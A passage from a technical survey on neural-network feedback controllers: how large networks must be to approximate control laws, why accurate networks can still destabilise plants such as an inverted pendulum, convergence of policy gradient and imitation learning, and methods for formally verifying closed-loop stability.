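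Ferlez and colleagues first determine how accurate a copy of the unknown controller must be. They choose a sampling time so short that the state moves by at most η between samples. Over such distances the unknown controller's command hardly changes, so if the copy is within μ/3 of it everywhere, the two commands differ by at most μ throughout the step. A standard inequality for differential equations then bounds the distance between the two resulting states, and they choose μ to keep that distance below δ. The unknown controller tolerates displacements of that size, so the copy also meets the specification.

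The second part bounds the number of pieces in the copy. X is divided into (ext(X)/η)^n cubes of side η. Near the centre of each cube, the copy is constant and equals the unknown controller's command at the centre. Linear interpolation fills the gaps between neighbouring cubes. Each cube adds at most n! Σ 2^(2k−1)/(n−k)! pieces, whatever the unknown controller's values are. The network's size depends only on the number of pieces, so it can be bounded without knowing the controller.

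With one input and 20 cubes along each side, the formula gives these sizes:

| States | Pieces per cube | Cubes | Linear pieces N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 246 | 8,000 | 1,968,000 |
| 4 | 3,944 | 160,000 | 631,040,000 |
| 12 | 5.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |

Ferlez and colleagues use a layout called a two-level lattice to turn a count of affine pieces into a network architecture. The network computes N affine functions of the state, takes the minimum within certain groups of them, and then takes the maximum of those minima. Every continuous piecewise affine function with at most N different affine pieces has this form. A designer can therefore tell from N which functions a lattice network can represent, but this is hard to tell in advance for an ordinary ReLU network.

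Ferlez and colleagues apply the formula to an inverted pendulum and obtain between 235 and 2,880 pieces, depending on μ. These practical-looking numbers depend on a very optimistic K. The published values of μ and η imply K = 0.1, so the torque could vary by no more than 0.2 over the whole region, although the motor's range is −6 to 6. Near the upright position, gravity alone requires the torque to change by at least 4.9 per radian. With K = 4.9 and μ = 0.1, the formula gives about 6.9 million pieces instead of 2,880.

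They trained a lattice network with 400 pieces on 8,400 examples from an expert controller, then simulated it from two starting states. Both runs met the specification, but with a realistic K the formula would not have guaranteed that 400 pieces were enough.

### Width and depth with a proof of convergence

Ferlez and colleagues size the network by counting linear pieces. Li and You (2026) give the width and depth directly in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* and prove that the closed loop converges, but their result covers only linear plants under MPC.

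They use the MPC's own optimal cost V as a Lyapunov function. Under the exact law, V falls at every step by at least c₃|x|², where |x| is the distance from the equilibrium. If the network's command is off by at most δ, V after the step is higher than it would have been by at most

c₄|x|δ + c₅δ².

As with the pendulum's torque error, V can stop falling only near the equilibrium. In this case, that means where |x| is comparable to δ, so the state converges to an invariant set around the equilibrium whose size is proportional to δ. Earlier analyses assumed that V is equally steep everywhere, which replaces |x|δ with δ and gives a set whose size is proportional to √δ. They overestimated the effect of errors near the equilibrium, where V is nearly flat.

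Input limits need separate treatment because MPC often commands the largest permitted input, and even a slight error by the network could then push the input over the limit. Li and You therefore make the network imitate a version of the MPC law with slightly tighter limits, which leaves room for the error.

The size comes from two whole numbers, a for width and b for depth, that satisfy

a²b² log₃(a + 2) ≥ (524 · √(nm) · R · D · L/δ)^n.

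D is the radius of the region of starting states, L is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law, and R measures how lopsided the set of permitted inputs is (R = 1 for a single input with equal limits in both directions). The network has 11b + 19 + 2n layers and a width of roughly m · 3^(n+3) · a.

Halving δ multiplies the right-hand side by 2^n. If the width stays the same, b² has to grow by that factor, so b grows by a factor of 2^(n/2), which is 2 for two states and 64 for twelve. This exponent is half the one for a single hidden layer with p = 1. Extra width helps slightly more than extra depth because of the logarithm, but the computing time for each command grows with the square of the width and only in proportion to the depth, so Li and You favour depth. L and δ enter only as a ratio, so making the control law half as steep helps as much as tolerating twice the error.

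A uniform error bound δ requires a large network when the state has to end up very close to the equilibrium, because δ must then be tiny everywhere. Li and You observe that such accuracy is only needed near the equilibrium. If the permitted error is proportional to |x|, with a small enough factor, the state converges to the equilibrium itself. Their second design comes close to this, with a permitted error that is a small constant near the equilibrium, grows in proportion to |x| further out, and levels off at the largest value the first theorem allows.

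An ordinary network can meet such a bound if the controller rescales both its input and its output. Near the equilibrium, the controller multiplies the network's output by a small number, which also shrinks its errors. This alone would require the network to approximate a much steeper function there, so the controller also stretches the state before feeding it in, which flattens the function again. The stretching adds to the size of the region the network has to cover, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the accuracy, so the second bound contains ln(1/δ) where the first contains 1/δ.

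The numbers below illustrate the saving for a chain of oscillating masses with twelve states and three inputs. Each is a value of the right-hand side of the size condition.

| Final distance from equilibrium | Uniform error bound | State-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10⁸⁰ | about 10⁷³ |
| 0.001 | about 10¹⁰⁴ | about 10⁷⁷ |

Making the target a hundred times smaller multiplies the required network size by 10²⁴ under the first bound and by 10⁴ under the second. No computer could store either network, so the theorem's practical value lies in its recommended error profile.

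Li and You tested that profile on networks of ordinary size, with three hidden layers of 192 units. For the smaller target, the system settled about 0.0009 from the equilibrium with the network trained for uniform accuracy, and 0.00000035 from it with the scaled network. Far from the equilibrium, the scaled network had a larger maximum error (0.18 against 0.008), which raised the running cost there by less than 0.1%. These networks have no formal guarantee, and on 300,000 test states the scaled network for the smaller target exceeded its permitted error 0.6% of the time.

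### Plants that escape the exponential growth

All these formulas are for worst-case interactions between the states. In many machines, most states affect each other only weakly or not at all, and a network can take advantage of that.

Sperl and colleagues study networks that represent a control Lyapunov function, a function V that some permitted input can decrease at every state. Given V, the controller can pick the input that decreases it fastest. They call V d-separable if it is a sum of functions that each depend on their own group of at most d state variables. For such a V, the network consists of small parallel subnetworks, one for each group, and adds up their outputs.

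The sum contains at most n parts, so a total error of ε allows each part an error of ε/n. A part with d inputs and one continuous derivative needs a number of units proportional to (n/ε)^d, and n parts need n times as many. An earlier version of the paper, *Approximation of Separable Control Lyapunov Functions with Neural Networks*, gives the total as

nd + (a constant) · n^(d+1)/ε^d.

The number of states is now in the base instead of the exponent. Ignoring constants, a general function of twelve states needs 10¹² units for an error of 0.1, while a 2-separable one needs about 170,000. A controller also needs an accurate slope of V, since V′ depends on it. Sperl and colleagues prove a bound for the slope too. Its exponents are roughly twice as large, but it still grows polynomially with n.

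The pendulum's Lyapunov function is of this kind, since it can be written as 1.25(x₁ + 0.2x₂)² + 0.325x₂², which is a sum of two functions of one variable each when x₁ + 0.2x₂ replaces x₁ as a coordinate. Every linear plant that a linear law can stabilise also has such a function, because a suitable change of coordinates removes the mixed terms from a quadratic V, and the network's first layer can learn that change. A nonlinear plant whose linear approximation can be stabilised therefore has such a V in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

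Further from the equilibrium, Sperl and colleagues need more structure. Their main condition treats the plant as a network of subsystems, each with its own energy-like function and a limited influence on the others. In every cycle of influence, at least one subsystem must have an input strong enough to make its own function decrease as fast as desired. The whole plant then has a separable control Lyapunov function V. Not every plant satisfies this condition, and they also describe a plant with three states that has a control Lyapunov function but none that is a sum of functions of the individual states.

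One test of the method used five weakly coupled subsystems with two states each, and the ten coordinates were mixed at random to hide the grouping. Training took 470 seconds. On 200,000 new states, the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions was below one millionth, but the largest was 0.067, so the result is not yet a proof of stability. In versions of the plant with 2 to 16 states, each subnetwork needed only two to five units, and the total number of units grew almost in proportion to the number of states.

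Exact separability is a strong assumption for systems such as a line of vehicles in which each reacts to the one ahead. Sperl, Saluzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks*, relax it for value functions, which give the lowest total cost from each starting state. They assume that the influence of one subsystem on another fades with the number of links between them. They approximate the value function by a sum of local functions, each covering a subsystem and some of its neighbours up to l links away. The error at state x is at most |x|² times a factor that depends only on the influences beyond l links. If influence halves with every link in a line of vehicles, increasing l by one halves this factor, however long the line is. But a smaller error tolerance requires a larger l, and the size of the network for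 each local function still grows exponentially with the number of state variables it covers.

Smoother control laws may also need smaller networks, since n/p in ε^(−n/p) falls as p rises. In *Semiglobal Optimal Feedback Stabilization of Autonomous Systems via Deep Neural Network Approximation*, Kunisch and Walter (2020) study plants whose optimal law has a derivative that changes at a limited rate. The classical way to find such a law is to solve a partial differential equation for the value function on a grid. With 100 points per axis, a twelve-state quadrotor would need 10²⁴ grid points. Kunisch and Walter instead train the network in the closed loop, minimising the average cost over many starting states. They prove that stabilising networks exist and that the networks' laws converge to the optimal one.

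Their assumptions hold, for example, if the plant has a linear part that a linear control law can make decay at a certain rate and a nonlinear part whose slope stays below that rate. This condition allows only fairly mild nonlinearities. Their proof relies on universal approximation, so it does not give a number of units. Smoothness of this degree corresponds to roughly p = 2, which halves the exponent but does not remove it. For the exponent to stop growing, p would have to rise with the number of states, and Sperl and colleagues do not expect Lyapunov functions of deterministic plants to be that smooth in general. MPC laws with input limits are even less smooth, because they have a kink wherever an input reaches its limit.

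### Sufficient size, necessary size and finding the weights

None of the large numbers means that a controller has to be large. The linear law for the inverted pendulum, T = −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂, equals max(0, T) − max(0, −T), so a ReLU network with two hidden units reproduces it exactly, and the proof that V falls applies unchanged. The pendulum needs only one linear piece, but the formula of Ferlez and colleagues gives 8,000 for two states and 20 cubes per side, because it has to allow for every controller with a given Lipschitz constant, including those that vary as much as the constant permits.

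Li and You measured the same gap on a plant whose states are position and speed and whose input is acceleration. The MPC law has 115 regions. At the largest error their theorem permits, one admissible network is 666,000 units wide and 2,223 layers deep, with about 10¹⁵ parameters. They trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units and a total of 177 parameters. An exhaustive optimisation confirmed that its error relative to the tightened law was at most 0.000014 over the whole region. This bound was small enough to prove convergence to a set covering 1% of the region's area, and all 60 simulated trajectories reached that set within nine steps.

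Even the "best possible" rate ε^(−n/p) describes only the worst function in a class. No smaller network can approximate every function with p derivatives, but the control law for a particular drone may not be one of the hard ones. Sontag's theorem comes closer to a true minimum, since it identifies plants for which a single hidden layer fails at any width. For a typical plant with a smooth or piecewise affine law, nobody has a useful lower limit, and designers have no better method than to try several sizes and keep the smallest that works.

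Making a network large enough also guarantees only that good weights exist. Li and You, Sperl and colleagues, and Karg and Lucia all leave open whether training will find those weights, or how many samples it would take. The 177-parameter controller has a guarantee because Li and You checked its error after training, without using the size formula.

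## Why a network that fits its training data can still fail to stabilise

Training usually reduces a network's average error on a set of examples, but whether the plant settles depends on how the closed loop responds to the remaining error. Even a tiny error can make the equilibrium unstable.

### Two small errors on the pendulum

Suppose a network controls the inverted pendulum with the torque T = −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + e, where e is its error relative to the linear law. Near the upright, where sin x₁ is close to x₁, the closed loop is

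x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −2x₁ − 2x₂ + 8e.

With a constant error e, the pendulum is at rest when x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 4e, so an error of 0.01 makes it lean by 0.04 radians. The error does not change the slope of the control law, so the eigenvalues stay at −1 ± i and the leaning position is asymptotically stable. The network therefore holds the pendulum at this lean instead of upright.

Now let the error be 0.3x₁ within 0.02 radians of the upright and stay at 0.006 or −0.006 further out. Two extra ReLU units are enough to produce it. The error is zero at the upright and smaller than 0.01 everywhere, so this network scores better on any accuracy test. But near the upright it supplies only 0.2 units of torque per radian of lean instead of 0.5, which is too little to overcome gravity:

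x₂′ = 0.4x₁ − 2x₂.

The upright is still an equilibrium, but one eigenvalue is now +0.18, so it is unstable and a small lean doubles about every four seconds. Beyond 0.02 radians the error is constant again, and the pendulum comes to rest 4 × 0.006 = 0.024 radians (1.4 degrees) to one side or the other.

Any error whose slope at the upright exceeds 0.25 makes the upright position unstable, even if the error levels off at a millionth. A bound on the error's size can therefore only limit how far from the upright the pendulum settles. Both networks eventually keep the pendulum within 0.05 radians of the upright, but neither makes the upright asymptotically stable.

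*Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) proves such a limit for nonlinear plants whose equilibrium is exponentially stable under the exact law. As in Li and You's result for linear plants, the distance is proportional to the largest error δ. The constants are pessimistic because the proof combines several worst cases. For the pendulum and its quadratic V, these constants give a distance of about 44δ. An error of 0.01 therefore gives 0.44, which is eleven times the actual lean.

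### Accurate networks that failed

In the same paper, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues tested how often this matters in practice. The plant was an unstable version of Burgers' equation, which describes a simple one-dimensional flow. Its state was the value of the flow at 64 points, and the controller had two inputs. The expert was a program that computed the optimal manoeuvre from each of many random starting states. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 32 units on 8 to 128 of these manoeuvres, and trained ten networks of each type for each amount of data. They measured the error on 66,060 test states and then simulated each closed loop from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region.

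Ordinary networks needed high test accuracy before they were stable even close to the equilibrium. Higher accuracy made stability more likely farther out, but some very accurate networks still failed. In one simulation, the state followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then diverged.

One likely reason is that the largest error in a test set can be much lower than the true maximum, especially when the system has many state variables. Suppose the large errors fill a box that spans half the range of every state variable. The box takes up a quarter of the region for a pendulum, 1/4,096 of it for a twelve-state quadrotor and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of it for the 64-state flow. For the flow, 66,060 uniformly random test points would almost certainly all miss the box. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the maximum with an optimisation program instead of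 relying on random samples. Even the true maximum would not show whether the network has the wrong slope at the equilibrium.

### Adding a linear regulator

Their remedy starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This is the linear law u = −Kx that minimises a quadratic cost for the plant's linear approximation, and it stabilises the equilibrium. With the equilibrium at zero, the controller they call u-QRnet is

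u(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0),

where N is the network. A smooth limiter, which has slope one at the equilibrium, keeps the result within the input limits. Subtracting N(0) makes the target an exact equilibrium, so it would remove the pendulum's constant error. The network can still change the slope there, but LQR tolerates moderate slope errors. Another version, λ-QRnet, applies the same correction to the gradient of the optimal cost and calculates the command from that gradient.

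In the Burgers tests, every u-QRnet and λ-QRnet controller brought all 100 trajectories to the target, including controllers with very low test accuracy. But the more accurate controllers came closer to the optimal cost.

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, also remove the slope error:

u(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − Jx,

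where J is the matrix of N's slopes at the equilibrium. The controller's slope there is now exactly −K for any weights, so the equilibrium is always locally stable. A variant lets the network output a matrix and uses −Kx + [N(x) − N(0)]x, which has the same slope at zero. Both forms can still approximate any continuous law that is smooth near the equilibrium.

The correction has to be in place during training so that the training program can adjust N to compensate for it farther from the upright position. Subtracting 0.3x₁ from the finished pendulum network would fix its slope at the upright position but leave a torque error of −0.294 at a lean of one radian.

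The guarantee does not specify how large the stable region is, and tests on a simulated fixed-wing drone, the second plant, showed why that matters. The drone had 13 state variables and four inputs, and its starting states included any heading and roll angle and altitude errors of up to 150 metres. Most ordinary networks failed to bring the drone to its target, and many of their closed loops had an equilibrium far from it. In one run the drone closely followed the optimal path, then suddenly left it and settled into the wrong steady flight. The LQR-based networks did clearly better. They still failed from some starting states, but they recovered from some in which LQR alone failed. In one example, the quantity being minimised was 36% above the optimum with LQR and less than 1% above it with the matrix version.

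### Depth, steepness and stability

A network's architecture affects how steep its output can be. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) studies this through the network's Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For random weights with standard deviation s, the largest stretch factor of a matrix between layers of a and b units is on average at most s(√a + √b). Each extra layer contributes another factor, so the bound can grow exponentially with depth.

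To connect ρ with stability, they take a plant that is stable on its own and add a network f:

x′ = Ax + f(x).

Let V = xᵀPx, with P chosen so that V′ = −xᵀQx without the network. If f is zero at the equilibrium, it can raise V′ by at most 2λ_max(P)ρ|x|², where λ_max and λ_min denote the largest and smallest eigenvalues. V therefore keeps falling if

ρ < λ_min(Q) / (2λ_max(P)).

In Zhou and Schoellig's two-state example, setting Q to the identity matrix gives a limit of about 919. They drew 50 random networks for each of five layouts, all with 300 hidden units. The middle column below shows the result of their formula for each layout.

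| Hidden layers × units per layer | Bound on the expected Lipschitz constant | Stable closed loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 351 | 100% |
| 3 × 100 | 52,000 | 100% |
| 6 × 50 | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 40% |
| 15 × 20 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 32% |
| 30 × 10 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 32% |

The deeper, narrower networks were stable less often. However, the networks were untrained and had large weights (s = 1). With 100 units per layer, the upper bound grows with depth only if s exceeds 0.05. The stability condition is also sufficient but not necessary, since all 50 closed loops with three layers of 100 units were stable even though the bound for those networks is far above 919.

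A small Lipschitz constant helps here because the plant is stable without a controller, so the network can only disturb it. The inverted pendulum, however, falls unless the controller supplies more than 0.25 units of torque per radian, so a network whose output changes too little with the angle cannot stabilise it.

In *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018) trained 27 networks to fly a quadcopter in a vertical plane. The networks had one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 units, and each learned from 11.8 million examples of optimal commands. All 27 were stable near hovering, after a small shift of coordinates that put the equilibrium exactly on the target. The time a disturbance took to die down had no clear relation to the network's depth, width or test error.

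The networks with one hidden layer tolerated the most delay, even though they had by far the largest test errors. They remained stable until the state measurement was about 0.14 seconds old, while the deeper networks became unstable at delays between 0.022 and 0.091 seconds.

### What gradient descent is known to find

So far we have taken the weights as given, but reinforcement learning has to find them. It usually does this with policy gradient methods, which estimate how the total cost changes with the weights and adjust the weights to reduce it. PPO, which was used to train most of the robots described earlier, is a policy gradient method.

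For linear plants with a quadratic cost, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent on the cost converges to the optimal controller if it starts from one that stabilises the plant. The controller is u = −Kx, and C(K) is the expected total cost over all future time from a random starting state. The result is not obvious, because C is not convex. With three or more states, the average of two stabilising choices of K can fail to stabilise the plant and so have infinite cost.

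The proof relies on a property called gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ|∇C(K)|²,

where K* is the best law and λ is a constant that depends on the plant, the cost and the starting states. If the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero too, so every flat point is a global optimum. This requires starting states that vary in every direction, because otherwise some errors in K would never affect the cost.

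The other difficulty is that C rises to infinity at the boundary of the stabilising laws. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with cost x² + u² per step and x = 1 at the start. Under u = −Kx, the total cost is

C(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − (1.1 − K)²),

which is finite only for K between 0.1 and 2.1. The minimum is 1.77, at K = 0.70. At K = 0.11 the cost is 51 and its slope is about −5,000, so a gradient step with step size 0.01 would throw K to about 50, far outside the stabilising range. Fazel and colleagues therefore choose a step size that depends on the starting cost and is small enough to keep every later K stabilising. The number of steps then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy wanted.

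The method also works without a model of the plant. It perturbs K at random, runs simulations and estimates the gradient from their costs. The number of simulations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the method must start from a stabilising law.

*Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2020) proves that policy gradient methods converge for plants with random disturbances and a finite time horizon. *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends global convergence to problems that are close to linear-quadratic.

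Several steps of the proof fail for deep networks and strongly nonlinear plants. Gradient domination relies on an exact formula for the cost of a linear control law, and no such formula exists for a general network. Without gradient domination, points where the gradient is zero can be far from optimal. For example, if every hidden ReLU unit outputs zero at all the states visited in training, small changes to the hidden weights have no effect, and the gradient can vanish while the controller outputs a constant command.

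Cost is a less reliable guide to stability on a nonlinear plant than on a linear one. A linear control law stabilises a linear plant from every starting state or from none, so a finite total cost proves stability. On a nonlinear plant, a law may succeed from some states and fail from others. Even a fairly good controller can then have an infinite expected cost over infinite time, which gives gradient descent no usable starting point. Training programs avoid this by using short runs or giving less weight to later costs, but many unstable controllers then have a finite cost too, so reducing it no longer guarantees stability.

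### Errors that compound in imitation

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert instead of searching for a good controller. The training examples come from states the expert visits, but a small error by the network can take the system to states the expert never reached. The network's commands may be worse there, driving the system even further from the states in the training data.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a network trained to imitate an expert controller can fail even when the plant is strongly stable. The paper assumes that the effect of any disturbance to the state or the commands dies away exponentially, both for the plant alone and for the plant under the expert's control. The plant and the expert are also smooth and deterministic. The training program is given n demonstrations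 of H steps each, but not the plant's equations, and it cannot consult the expert or try out the plant.

The result covers every training method that produces a "simple" controller, meaning a smooth function of the present state, possibly with random noise that is the same at every state. For some plants and experts, an imitator can have an average error of order ε on the expert's own states, but the extra cost when any simple controller runs the plant is at least of order

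1.05^H · ε,

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is. After 200 steps, or four seconds at 50 commands per second, the factor is about 17,000.

The argument uses two plants that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In one numerical example, the first state variable evolves as follows.

Plant A: x₁(t+1) = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁
Plant B: x₁(t+1) = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁

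Both plants are stable without any control, though plant A's stability depends on x₁ also feeding into x₂. Expert A uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂, and expert B uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂, so each brings x₁ to zero in one step. In the relevant demonstrations, x₁ is zero throughout, so both experts command u₁ = −0.6x₂, and the data do not show which plant is present.

A smooth imitator that matches these data has the form u₁ = ax₁ − 0.6x₂ near the equilibrium, where the data do not determine a. Each step multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.4 + a on plant A and by a − 0.9 on plant B. The error shrinks only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4 on plant A and between −0.1 and 1.9 on plant B, so no single value works for both plants. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the error grows by 15% per step on either plant, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

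Sending no command would keep both plants stable, but it would not copy the expert's response to x₂. The construction introduces the initial error in x₁ by adding another region where the expert follows a nonlinear function that a finite number of examples cannot determine exactly.

In simulations of a plant that is stable without control, the cloned controller performed worse when run on the plant as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Random commands did better than every trained controller because the plant's stability kept their effects from building up.

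The restriction to simple controllers matters when the plant is stable. If the plant may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a growth factor of 2^H, again up to a ceiling, for all controllers, including those with memory. That proof requires the number of states to grow with the logarithm of H.

### Remedies for compounding error

A common remedy for stable plants is action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of commands and the machine carries out several of them before the network receives the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable on its own. During each chunk, the plant's stability shrinks earlier errors, and the network has fewer chances to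 amplify them.

Many robot arms meet this condition because the network only chooses target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. The torque-controlled inverted pendulum does not meet it. Near the upright position, a lean grows about fourfold during a one-second chunk, so chunking would make the pendulum harder to stabilise.

For unstable plants, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands in some demonstrations so that the data include the expert's recovery from small deviations. Because an imitator's mistakes also enter through the commands, the noise pushes the plant in the same directions as those mistakes would. The noise does not have to reach every state. In the pair of plants above, even a slight push along x₁ would reveal whether the expert's correction is −1.4x₁ or 0.9x₁.

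DAgger, the older alternative, runs the partly trained network, collects the expert's actions for the states reached, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues prove that these repeated queries are unnecessary when the expert makes the closed loop stable in the strong sense above. In simulations of a running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as the repeated methods. Adding noise was more reliable on a simulated humanoid, partly because a poorly trained network led DAgger to unhelpful states.

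These results bound the average deviation from the expert over a fixed number of steps, but they do not prove that the closed loop converges from every starting state. The impossibility result for stable plants depends on the plant's equations being unknown. If engineers know the equations, they could restrict training to controllers that stabilise the plant, as Simchowitz and colleagues point out, although finding such controllers may take a great deal of computation.

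## Proving that a finished network controller is stable

After training, an engineer has a model of the plant, a network with fixed weights and usually a candidate Lyapunov function V. The candidate may be the quadratic function from the linearised loop, or a second network. What remains is to prove that V falls along every motion that starts in some region around the equilibrium. If g(x) is the state one step after x under the network's control, the condition in discrete time is

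V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, the smallest fraction of V that has to disappear at each step. The condition must hold at infinitely many states, so a program has to prove it for whole regions at a time.

### Limits on what a program can decide

Deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is NP-hard even if the network has a single neuron, as Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

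With more neurons the situation is worse. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every ReLU network, even when the plant is linear. The proof builds on an older theorem about systems of the form x(k+1) = sat(Dx(k)), where D is a matrix and sat clips each entry to the range from −1 to 1. No algorithm can decide whether all such systems are stable. But

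sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1,

so each of them is also a closed loop in which a ReLU network controls the plant x(k+1) = u(k). A program that could decide stability for all ReLU loops could therefore decide it for the clipped systems too, which is impossible.

Verifiers avoid this result because they may return "unknown" and usually check one candidate V on a bounded region. The check still takes a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network follows a different linear law for each combination. The pendulum network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, conceivable combinations. Few of them can occur because the pendulum has only two state variables, but the verifier has to find out which ones.

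### Why the region is a level set

Many verifiers accept only box-shaped regions. Showing that V falls everywhere in a box around the equilibrium does not by itself prove stability, because the state may leave the box. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) give an example in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. Under x(k+1) = 2x(k), every nonzero state grows without bound. Yet V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, except at zero. V falls because it has a peak at the equilibrium, where a Lyapunov function should have its lowest point.

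Requiring V to be lowest at the equilibrium rules out this example, but the proof still needs a set that the state cannot leave. A level set, V < ρ, provides one. Li and colleagues turn the requirement into a condition on a box B that contains the states of interest. For every x in B, at least one of these must be true:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

States outside the level set pass the check automatically. From a state inside it, the next state has a lower V and is still in the box, so it is also inside the level set. The check requires g(x) to stay in B because a discrete step can jump out of the box to states where V has not been checked. A continuous motion cannot jump, but it can leave the box through any face that the level set touches. The continuous-time check therefore also requires that the velocity not point outwards wherever V is at most ρ on a face.

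An engineer could instead check the whole box and then look for the largest level set inside it. Li and colleagues advise against this because a V that works on the level set may still fail in the corners of the box. In many dimensions, the corners make up almost all of the box's volume, so most of the check would cover states that the proof doesn't need. A twelve-dimensional ball, for example, fills only about one part in 3,000 of the smallest cube around it.

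The same approach covers bounded disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, so that V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If ν ≤ κρ, then V(next) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ for every state in the level set, so the state stays in the set despite the disturbance. The verifier has to check every combination of state and disturbance, so each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the box.

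### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

V does not change at the equilibrium, so no program can prove that V strictly decreases on a box containing that point. Near the equilibrium, V decreases very slowly. For the pendulum under its linear law, V′ is roughly −(x₁² + x₂²) near the upright position, or about −0.0001 at a distance of 0.01. Even slightly loose bounds on V′ will include zero there.

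For continuous time, Li and colleagues exclude the inner part of the region, where V is below a level c₁. They prove that V falls at a guaranteed rate wherever it lies between c₁ and a higher level c₂. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. They regard this as essentially a proof of the region of attraction, since the inner set is small in practice.

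However, even a small hole can contain an unstable equilibrium that the test misses. The earlier pendulum network had a small torque error that made the upright unstable and left the pendulum leaning by 0.024 radians. With c₁ = 0.003 and c₂ = 3.5, this network passes the test because all the states at which V rises lie inside the hole. The test correctly shows that the lean ends up below 0.053 radians, or three degrees, but not that the pendulum returns to the upright.

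To close the gap, the engineer can linearise the loop at the equilibrium and check its eigenvalues. This check would have revealed the unstable eigenvalue at +0.18. The linearised loop also gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for a small neighbourhood, which the engineer must show covers the entire hole. This is often simple for a ReLU network, because the network is linear, apart from a constant, near the equilibrium unless a unit switches exactly there.

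Tolerances have a similar effect. In one of Li and colleagues' discrete-time examples, κ is 0.1 and the verifier accepts V(next) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This guarantees a decrease in V only while V is above 10⁻⁵, so it proves convergence to a small set rather than to a point.

### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver searches for values that make a formula true. To prove that V falls, the engineer uses the solver to search for a counterexample, which is a state outside the hole where V(x) ≤ ρ and V′(x) ≥ 0. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the proof is complete.

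Control engineers most often use the solver dReal for this, which handles sines, exponentials and tanh units as well as polynomials. It divides the region into boxes, bounds every expression in the formula on each box, and discards boxes in which the formula cannot be true. To guarantee that the search ends, it uses a tolerance δ and reports either that the formula has no solution or that a version loosened by δ has one.

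The second answer may be a false alarm. With δ = 0.001, the loosened condition for the pendulum is V′ ≥ −0.001. Every state within about 0.03 of the upright satisfies this condition, even under the linear law, for which V does fall. The hole must therefore be larger than that. A smaller hole requires a smaller δ and usually more boxes.

Satisfiability solvers place few restrictions on the plant, the network or V, but they are slow on large networks. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the solvers' limited use of graphics processors, which can bound many boxes at once. Their verifier can read scripts written for dReal with one line changed.

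### Mixed-integer programs

For ReLU networks, the on-off combinations can go directly into an optimisation problem. Suppose a unit's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. A variable a, which may only be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on, and four inequalities fix its output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly, and the solver can maximise V(next) − V(x) over the region. A negative maximum proves that V decreases from every state in the region, while a positive one comes with a state at which V rises.

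Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. If the bound from the linear program is good enough, the solver can discard all the combinations it covers. Otherwise, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit whose input can change sign, but units that are always on or always off add no cases.

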